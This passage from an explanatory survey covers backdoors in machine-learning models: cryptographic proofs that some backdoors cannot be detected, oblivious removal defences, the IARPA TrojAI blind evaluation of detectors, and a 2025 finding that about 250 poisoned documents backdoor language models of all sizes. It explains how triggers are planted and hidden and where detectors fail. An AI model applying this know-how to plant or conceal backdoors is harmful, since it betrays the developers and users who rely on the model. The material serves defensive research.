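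In one case with 5% of the pictures poisoned, the assumption failed at first. A random half of that dataset contains about 1,250 poisoned pictures, which taught the network the backdoor so well that adding another poisoned one made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers used the strength estimates to separate poisoned pictures from clean ones, the ROC-AUC was only 0.61. Training on random 30% samples instead raised it to 0.99. But they could compute these figures only because they knew which pictures were poisoned, which a defender would not know.

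Each experiment took about a day on 16 graphics processors, even though a single network trained in 40 seconds, so training 100,000 copies of a large language model is infeasible. As with spectral signatures, the deletions are weak evidence of an attack, because when 1.5% of the pictures are poisoned, at least 85% of the deleted ones are clean. All eight datasets contained poison, so the experiments give no false positive rate for clean datasets.

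### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can work out how to get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

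To say precisely what it would mean for the bank to be unable to notice, let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ one from the dishonest version. A test $T$ is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it considers the model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big|\le \text{a negligible amount}.$$

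The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false positive rate. A test that flags 80% of backdoored models must therefore flag almost exactly 80% of clean ones, and its ROC-AUC is practically 0.5. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. The definition doesn't rule out finding the backdoor by trying every possible key, which could in principle break most encryption too.

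Goldwasser and colleagues apply this definition to tests with black-box access and to those with white-box access. In their proof, white-box access includes the training data.

### Why a signature hides a backdoor from black-box tests

The black-box proof relies on digital signatures, which people use to show that a message or software comes from a particular sender. The sender has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but producing a valid signature without the signing key is computationally infeasible.

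Goldwasser and colleagues combine an ordinary model $h$ with a signature check. The combined model $\tilde h$ treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, $\tilde h$ gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as $h$. The proof that no black-box test can detect this works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that an efficient black-box test can distinguish $\tilde h$ from $h$.
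2. The test receives only answers, so it must have sent an input on which the two models answer differently.
3. The models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature.
4. The test has therefore produced a valid signature without the signing key.
5. This would break the signature scheme, so if the scheme is secure, no such test exists.

The argument applies to any classifier $h$. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

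An inspector with white-box access can read all the model's weights but still cannot find an input that activates the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the inspector may notice the signature check itself. The inspector might therefore be able to say that the model contains a backdoor without being able to demonstrate it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone construct new ones. If the bank found a suspicious application in its records, it could show that this application activates the backdoor, but it could not produce others.

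They also proved that an attacker can convert any network into one that computes the same function but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent. Developers therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, although they would presumably be suspicious of a network that training didn't change at all.

### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

The white-box proof covers two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer between input and output. In the main one, the classifier is

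$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The training program draws the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution and the shifts $b_i$ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights $w_i$ from the data. Researchers call the cosine terms random Fourier features.

A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution. Their values cluster at regular intervals along one secret direction but look like ordinary normal draws in the directions perpendicular to it. Cryptographers call such distributions "Gaussian pancakes" because they form thin, evenly spaced layers. The secret direction is the key. Adding the secret vector to an input approximately reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the classification.

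Anyone who knows the direction can see the bunching immediately. Finding the bunching without the key is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and have built new encryption standards on them.

The proof shows that a reliable detector for these backdoored models could also be used to break codes. A codebreaker who wants to know whether the vectors in a batch are normal draws or pancakes could use them as the hidden layer of a network, train the output weights in the usual way, and run the detector on the finished model. The result would show which kind of vectors they were, and so solve the lattice problem. Spectral signatures therefore can't work here, and neither can any efficient detector invented later. Inspecting the training data doesn't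 help either, because the attacker never altered it.

The other kind of network uses ReLU instead of the cosine as its non-linear step. Its proof depends on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in high-dimensional noise.

This backdoor is easier to expose than the signature backdoor once someone has used it. The attacker adds the same vector to every input, so an investigator who obtained an application from before and after the change could subtract one from the other to recover the key. They could then check whether the weights bunch along the key's direction.

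### Verified training with dishonest random numbers

The bank might demand cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Such a proof is possible, but producing it takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The dishonest company could still pass the check, because it did run that program on that data and tampered only with the random numbers that the program used for the hidden layer. Even if the company handed over those numbers, no efficient test could distinguish them from numbers generated honestly.

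Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several remedies. The bank could supply the random numbers, or the company could prove that it drew them correctly. Several servers could also generate them jointly, which works if at least one is honest. Committing to random seeds in advance serves a similar purpose. These remedies all require the bank to know which program the company should run. A customer who pays for expertise as well as computing power usually leaves that choice to the supplier, and Goldwasser and colleagues left this harder case for future work.

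### How far the cryptographic proof reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are classifier backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too strong if taken literally, because the proof doesn't cover every backdoor, and Neural Cleanse detects some.

Most backdoors found in practice come from doctored training examples, which neither construction uses. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the success of spectral methods suggests data poisoning is unlikely to meet their definition of undetectability. An attacker who can only add pictures to a public website also cannot control the random numbers or the architecture.

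The white-box proof is narrower than the black-box one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution gives the attacker a precise target to imitate. Ordinary training changes every layer, and nobody has a comparable description of what the weights of an honestly trained language model should look like. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) says that the 2022 work did not settle the question of white-box undetectability for general models.

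A further objection, from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), is that Goldwasser and colleagues never measured how much more the key's owner can do than an outsider. Clean models have adversarial examples too. For the cosine network, an outsider can efficiently find stronger ones than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, even though it is undetectable.

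Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended the theory by planting white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program to hide its workings, which is still far too slow for practical use. As Bogdanov and colleagues observe, the "honest" models in the 2024 proof must also contain scrambled circuits, so the proof doesn't show that a backdoored model would resemble one from ordinary training. Other researchers have built language-model backdoors that no efficient attacker can trigger without the key, even with all the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, these backdoors don't achieve full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might still detect them.

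Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks, which holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. Their proof requires a first layer that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ using random weights that training does not change. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The difference between any test's detection rate and its false positive rate is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a hundredfold, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1, which is small but not negligible. They also show that an efficient test can achieve a difference of roughly this size.

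Their backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, rather than flipping a classification. This might help someone disguise a forbidden image as a harmless one. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer chooses a secret first and then draws weights to fit it. The backdoored model differs mainly in that someone knows the secret, and an examiner can't tell from the weights whether anyone does.

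### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank may not need to know whether its classifier has a backdoor if it can make any backdoor harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $7+5$ modulo 100, a user picks a random number, say 62, and asks the program for $7+62$, which is 69, and $5-62$, which is 43 modulo 100. The user then asks for $69+43$, which is 12 modulo 100. The chance that all three answers are correct is about 61%. If the user repeats the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error is below about 1%, even though the user never finds out which inputs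 the program gets wrong.

The same trick works for a model whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To get an answer for an input $x^*$, which the attacker may have chosen, the defence picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, runs the model on those instead, and extrapolates from the two outputs to $x^*$. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The model is accurate on most inputs, so its outputs at the random points are usually accurate even if its output at $x^*$ is malicious. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas the data needed to train a new linear model does. But small errors at the random points become larger at $x^*$, by a factor that grows with the number of variables.

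The defence needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about the backdoor, but it requires the true labels to follow a simple pattern. The 2024 proofs cover labels close to linear functions, polynomials, and a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs or the best replies of a chatbot follow such a pattern, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary.

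The 2022 work proposed a simpler defence, which averages the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. It works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. But an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it, and the 2024 work no longer describes this as an effective defence against malicious backdoors.

Removing a backdoor is more useful to the bank than to an investigator, because a defence that treats clean and backdoored models alike leaves no evidence of whether there was a backdoor.

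### When detection is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task than judging a whole model. The defender receives a model together with one particular input and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. They formulate this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
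2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could make the two cases look the same, and the defender could do no better than guess.

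With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. The defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 minus a constant times $\varepsilon$ times the VC dimension, so rarer backdoors are easier to catch. A function from a simple class has to be unusual to make an exception for very few inputs. The defender can repeatedly learn a more typical function from a small random sample of the model's answers, then check whether most of these functions disagree with the model about the suspicious input.

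This strategy can be very slow, but Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast version exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples. For decision trees, the defender doesn't have to learn anything. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer, and the defender only has to count those tests.

To see why, take a tree with 1,000 leaves and inputs made of random bits. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 20 with probability $2^{-20}$, so it reaches some leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. Suppose the attacker's tree differs from the original on at most one input in $2^{40}$. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $d$ in the original tree and $d^*$ in the attacker's, the trees differ on every input that reaches the same two leaves. These inputs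 make up at least $2^{-(d+d^*)}$ of the total, so $d+d^*$ must be at least 40. Since $d$ is almost certainly less than 20, $d^*$ must be more than 20. A defender who flags every input that reaches depth 20 or more will therefore catch the trigger about 99.9% of the time, with a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

Neural networks are harder to defend because they can imitate general circuits. Christiano and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for circuits of moderate size. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of circuit used in the proof, though it may well produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense.

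Even in that construction, a defender who had the secret key from which the attacker built the function could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying games in which the defender also knows something about how the model was made. A training record might make it feasible to detect backdoors that can't feasibly be detected from the finished model alone.

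## TrojAI: the US government's blind test of backdoor detectors

The proofs limit what any detector can achieve, but they don't show how well detectors work on backdoors planted by ordinary means. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tried to measure this in a programme called TrojAI. From 2020, research teams wrote detectors, and government testers ran them on thousands of models the teams had never seen.

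IARPA's programme web page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A saboteur could train it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. IARPA wanted software that would find such a backdoor in a finished model before anyone deployed it.

### How the test worked

Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the teams, and the standards institute NIST ran the hidden tests. During the programme, the testers trained 19,264 models in 27 sets, roughly half of them with backdoors. Most sets each belonged to a competition round on one type of model. A 2021 round on programs that classify text by tone had 2,664 models. The first round on large language models, in 2024, had only 24.

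For most rounds, the testers divided the models into three parts. They published the first with labels so that the teams could develop their detectors. They hid the other two, using the second for scoring and the third to check whether the teams had tuned their detectors to the second through repeated attempts.

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how the teams packaged each detector as a self-contained program, which the testers ran before posting the results on a public leaderboard. The program had no network connection, and the teams could not adjust it while it ran or look for a backdoor by examining a model's answers themselves.

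The first backdoors resembled the one in BadNets. A coloured polygon on a traffic sign changed how the model classified it. Later ones were more varied. Some polygons worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some triggers changed the colours of the whole picture, like a photo filter. In an object detector, which finds and labels several things in a picture, a patch could make a single zebra disappear from the results. A game-playing agent that normally avoided lava walked into it after seeing a certain pattern.

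The testers also tried to keep badly trained models from looking like backdoored ones. They aimed for high accuracy and used adversarial training, which teaches a model to answer correctly even when someone slightly alters the input to fool it. According to *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a catalogue entry for the unused models, the testers held back some models because their accuracy or attack success rate was too low. This made the labels more trustworthy, but the detectors were mostly tested on backdoors that worked almost every time.

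Each detector had to give the probability that a model had a backdoor. At first, the testers scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a 50% chance of having a backdoor, the penalty is 0.69. At 90% it is 2.3, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. In the August 2020 round, one team's detector had an average penalty of 6.19, far worse than answering 50% every time, even though its ROC-AUC was 0.71. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving detection. The testers later made ROC-AUC the main measure.

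### Looking for traces in the weights

One of the two main approaches was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. A method from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) illustrates why a backdoor might cause such anomalies. In the last layer of a typical classifier, each class has its own row of weights. The classifier multiplies these by the activations from the layer before, which are never negative, and adds up the results to get the class's score. If a trigger must make the classifier label every kind of picture as a speed-limit sign, the speed-limit row has to give a high score to a very wide range of activations, so it tends to accumulate large positive weights.

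The method adds up each row and checks whether the largest sum is an outlier. Suppose that nine classes have sums between 2 and 3, and the tenth has a sum of 6. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

$$Q=\frac{6-3}{6-2}=0.75.$$

For ten values, anything above about 0.47 is unusual at the 95% level, so the method would flag this model. But the reasoning applies only to triggers that work on every class, and many TrojAI triggers worked on only one class.

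Most weight-analysis methods combined many weaker clues. The ICSI team calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and trained a second program to tell the published clean models from the backdoored ones. Another method used individual weights, choosing the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then up to 1,000 weights within them, and fitting a linear formula that separated the two groups.

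The arbitrary order of neurons made detection harder, because the same position can mean different things in two networks trained from different random starting points. Sorting the weights by size avoids this problem but discards their positions. On one set of digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On traffic-sign classifiers that the testers had fine-tuned from existing models, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. Models fine-tuned from the same model still have their neurons in roughly the same order, so position is useful evidence.

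Weight analysis is fast, but it worked less well on larger models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs fewer, bigger changes. They add that the comparison is imperfect because larger models also give the detector more features to learn from, so it needs more examples.

Another drawback is that weight analysis produces only a probability that a model has a backdoor. It doesn't reveal a trigger to test, so investigators can't directly confirm that a flagged model misbehaves.

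### Searching for triggers at scale

Trigger inversion can supply that evidence. The TrojAI teams started from the same idea as Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that changes a classifier's answers, but they had to make the search faster and extend it to other kinds of models.

Detectors had to be fast because the testers set time limits. One object-detection round allowed ten minutes per model, while several existing scanners needed about 50 hours. A Purdue University group reduced the work by running a short search first and continuing only with the most promising combinations of object, target and position. For image classifiers, the same group devised a search that repeatedly switches to the label on which it is making the best progress. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two older methods that examine every label in full.

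Text needed a different search. A program can make a pixel slightly redder and see whether the result improves, but it can't make a word slightly more like "tomatoes". PICCOLO, also from the Purdue group, gets around this as follows:

1. Insert an unknown word into some sample sentences, and represent it by a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary.
2. Adjust the probabilities by gradient descent until the model misclassifies the sentences.
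3. Take the words with the highest probabilities as suspects.
4. Check whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them.

The search rarely recovers the exact trigger, and the last step compensates for this. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, most of them from TrojAI.

For large language models, the group looked for the planted response instead of the trigger. A backdoored model tends to complete its planted response once it has the first word, even without the trigger. The group's program, BAIT, tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the start of an answer to ordinary prompts and follows the most likely continuations. It flags the model if one sequence remains very probable from start to finish. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the first language-model round, as did an SRI method that looks for unusually well-memorised sequences.

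These perfect scores come from only 12 hidden models, and the backdoors were easy to find. The testers had trained the models on fixed phrases. One model, for example, always followed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer" because this trigger appeared so often in its fine-tuning data. In later models, the testers planted a change of behaviour instead of a fixed reply. One such model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to it.

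Trigger inversion also finds patterns that nobody planted. The Purdue group built a filter called Ex-Ray to remove these. Suppose a search has found a pattern that makes a classifier mistake one sign for another. Ex-Ray first looks for a small set of neurons that distinguish the two signs, such that swapping their activity makes the classifier mistake each sign for the other. It then does the same for pictures of the first sign with and without the pattern. If the two sets of neurons overlap heavily, the pattern probably just resembles the second sign, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. The filter improved the accuracy of three scanners by 2% to 41%. It would presumably also dismiss a planted trigger that resembles the target class closely enough.

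TrojAI researchers also showed that an attacker can build a backdoor that evades gradient-based trigger inversion.

### Results by type of model

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in selected rounds. A dash means their main results for that approach do not include the round.

| Models under test | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
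| Image classifiers, 2020–21 (four rounds) | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Text-tone classifiers, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question-answering models, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
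| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Neither approach was always better, and both had trouble with the network-traffic models, which are used to detect signs that an attacker is controlling a computer remotely. Some of the results listed under trigger inversion come from related methods. For the game-playing agents, for example, SRI measured how strongly small changes in an agent's input affected its decisions, without explicitly reconstructing a trigger. The results for both approaches are the best from several teams and many submissions, so a user who had to pick one detector in advance should expect somewhat worse performance.

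High scores are also less reassuring when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test where half the models have backdoors, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one in 1,000 models on a download site has a backdoor, scanning 100,000 of them would produce 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

### Why success in one round did not always carry over

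The testers examined whether a detector was fitted too closely to its round, either because it had memorised the published models or because it had learned something true only of that round.

To check for memorisation, they compared each detector's results on the published and hidden models of the February 2021 image round. Three early submissions from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones. Results on the two hidden parts were similar, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the scoring models.

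Detectors can overfit this way because a round might offer only a hundred or so labelled models, each with millions of weights. With so many weights, some will separate the clean models from the backdoored ones by chance. Later rounds included fewer examples, in some cases one clean model and one backdoored one, to push the teams towards more general methods.

To see whether detectors were specialised to their own round, the testers ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. Some detectors that did well in the December 2020 round did poorly on the rounds before and after it, and none from that round worked well on the February 2021 models. The Purdue and Rutgers team improved with experience, and its last detectors did well on two of the three rounds and reasonably well on the third.

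In the first object-detection round, whose models used only two architectures and one dataset, the method that fitted a linear formula to individual weights had a ROC-AUC of 0.96. In the second, which had three architectures and several datasets, the same version of the method scored 0.52, even though the researchers had retrained it on the new models. Its high score in the first round may have depended on how similar that round's models were.

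Some detectors did transfer. SRI's detector for game-playing agents had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 in a new environment without any tuning. Combining detectors also helped. For the December 2020 round, the testers combined 17 detectors from three teams and achieved a cross-entropy of 0.148. Combinations of a single team's detectors were 0.08 to 0.23 worse on average.

### Clean models that most detectors got wrong

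When several different detectors flag the same clean model, the model itself may have a weakness that resembles a backdoor. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for such cases in the first 12 rounds. They took each team's best submission, counted a model as flagged if the submission gave it a probability of a backdoor above 50%, and picked out the clean models that at least half the teams had flagged.

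| Round | Type of model | Clean models | Misjudged by at least half the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classifiers | 50 | 7 (14%) |
| 2 | Image classifiers | 72 | 2 (3%) |
| 3 | Image classifiers | 144 | 11 (8%) |
| 4 | Image classifiers | 144 | 6 (4%) |
| 5 | Text-tone classifiers | 252 | 36 (14%) |
| 6 | Text-tone classifiers | 240 | 16 (7%) |
| 7 | Name-finding models | 192 | 8 (4%) |
| 8 | Question-answering models | 180 | 7 (4%) |
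| 9 | Several language tasks | 216 | 22 (10%) |
| 10 | Object detectors | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| 11 | Traffic-sign classifiers | 108 | 1 (1%) |
| 12 | PDF malware detectors | 60 | 2 (3%) |

The researchers called these models candidates for natural vulnerabilities, because a shared false alarm doesn't prove that a model has one. They left out rounds 2, 11 and 12, which had too few candidates, and looked for anything unusual in how the testers had trained the candidates from the other rounds.

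For each training setting, they compared the candidates with 10,000 random groups of the same size. They flagged the setting if the candidates differed more from the random groups than 95% of those groups differed from one another. In round 4, they flagged only the strength of adversarial training, which tended to be higher for the candidates. About one irrelevant setting in 20 would pass this threshold by chance, so a single flagged setting is weak evidence. But the same pattern appeared in round 5 and, as a general tendency, in other rounds.

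The testers used 11 datasets in round 5, but half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same one, a collection of Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. Candidates in rounds 6 and 9 also tended to come from a particular dataset. The reviews might contain misleading patterns that make a model vulnerable. Or the problem might be with the detectors, if the reviews differ so much from the other data that the detectors don't work properly on models trained on them.

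Reese and colleagues caution that these links did not appear in every round and that many models with the same settings caused no false alarms. They had not shown that adversarial training or a particular dataset caused the false alarms, or that the candidates contained any natural vulnerabilities. If adversarial training did contribute, the testers made some clean models harder to judge by using it as a precaution.

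### Making a trigger for a clean model

The researchers then ran a more direct test on the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. They used an optimiser to design patches that would make the models misclassify signs, and compared how well the patches worked on clean and backdoored models. They tried three patch sizes, on the sign and in the background.

Large patches often succeeded on both clean and backdoored models, probably because the classifier treated a large patch in the background as the main sign. Small patches on the signs were more informative because, like the planted triggers, they covered 5% to 15% of the sign. Some of these succeeded more than 80% of the time, but only on backdoored models. In many cases, the researchers had rediscovered the backdoor. When they attacked a class that had a planted trigger, 73% of these highly successful patches led to the same wrong label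 as the trigger, and some also looked like it.

After the researchers excluded patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. None of the remaining small patches on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the testers' own triggers worked almost every time. Plain black patches, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs generally did much worse than the optimised patches, so covering part of a sign doesn't explain the optimised patches' success.

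The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities were real but weaker than planted triggers, and did not seem to have distorted the programme's scores. That is plausible for round 11, but teams had agreed on the same wrong verdict for only one of its 108 clean models. The test therefore provides little evidence about round 5, where they had done so for 36. Natural vulnerabilities aren't always weaker, either, since "tomatoes" was a highly reliable trigger in the film-review model that Tao and colleagues had downloaded.

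### Weaknesses linked to time and place

Natural vulnerabilities need not involve patches. The researchers imagined a classifier that had learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base to make the classifier mistake the base for a school, without touching the model or its training data.

To search for such weaknesses, they trained a classifier on satellite pictures and asked whether its error rate for one type of building depended on something that should not matter, such as the hour or the cloud cover. Let $p$ be the error rate in one group of $n$ pictures, $p'$ the rate in another group of $n'$ pictures, and $p^*$ the rate in both together. The score is

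$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

If the classifier misclassified 30% of 1,000 morning pictures and 20% of 1,000 afternoon pictures, the score would be about 5.2. A difference that large would hardly ever arise by chance.

For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when the researchers compared pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with all the others. It was −15.5 for map zones from about 30° to 60° east, where the classifier made fewer errors than elsewhere. The researchers tried hundreds of time windows and kept the strongest, which inflates the scores, but not nearly enough to explain values this large.

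The hour itself may not have caused the difference. The method assumes that hour, month, location and cloud cover are independent of one another and of the type of building. But satellites may photograph some regions at particular times, and military bases may look different from one region to another. The researchers described this work as exploratory. Their next step would have been to check whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms.

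### Weaker backdoors

Strength can help distinguish planted triggers from natural vulnerabilities only if attackers plant strong triggers. In another experiment, Reese and colleagues tested four detectors that had perfect scores on the original language-model round, this time using 12 backdoors with lower attack success rates. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Twelve backdoors are too few to rank the detectors, but they show that a perfect score on reliable backdoors doesn't guarantee good results on less reliable ones.

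An attacker might well accept a backdoor that works only some of the time. If a trigger makes a malware detector miss one dangerous file in three, the attacker can send several files. A low success rate also makes the backdoor harder to distinguish from an ordinary error, both with a backdoor detector and when a person investigates the failure.

### Looking at internal activity

The researchers also tried to detect backdoors with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998 or 0.865, depending on where the researchers had placed the planted response in training. Both scores are far better than guessing. But a probe learns from labelled examples, and an investigator who suspects an unknown backdoor may have none that resemble it.

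A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels. It is a small network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original activity from that list. In a common version, training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|,$$

where $x$ is the original activity, $\hat x$ the reconstruction and $f_i$ the numbers in the list. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps most of the numbers at zero. The hope is that each number, called a feature, will stand for one recognisable idea, which single neurons often don't.

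The researchers compared a clean question-answering model with one that gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers, and some features seemed to correspond to ideas such as quantity, music or past time.

They then prepared texts containing the trigger, a harmless substitute or neither. In each text, they recorded which features were active on a neutral word, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh". If the autoencoder had captured the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the active features much more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. The results were inconclusive. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret with one model of each kind, because any two models differ in many other ways.

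### False alarms after TrojAI

Reese and colleagues consider the false-positive problem partly overcome, but they also call for methods that can tell malicious backdoors from natural vulnerabilities. These positions are compatible. Filters such as Ex-Ray reduced false alarms, and the teams could check their progress because the testers knew which models they had altered. Most of the planted triggers were also more reliable than anything the researchers found in the clean traffic-sign models.

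An investigator examining a model from an unknown supplier has neither advantage. If they find a patch that fools the model on 70% of pictures, the patch could be exploiting a weak backdoor or a strong natural vulnerability, and they can't tell which from the success rate alone.

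## 250 poisoned documents in a language model's training text

TrojAI's teams examined finished models. A company that trains its own language model can also look for poison earlier, in the training text, but there is far too much text for anyone to read. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that about 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tried.

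### Seventy-two poisoned models

The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They used the common ratio of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in total.

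Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. Anthropic explains that this behaviour is easy to measure straight after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Many behaviours that are more harmful, such as writing insecure code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

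The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big).$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The table gives approximate results for 250 poisoned documents, which totaled about 420,000 tokens.

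| Weights in the model | Tokens of training text | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The backdoor worked at least as well in the largest models as in the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to make the backdoor work in models of any size.

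A plausible explanation is that clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to change what the model has learned about the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could partly offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the training data.

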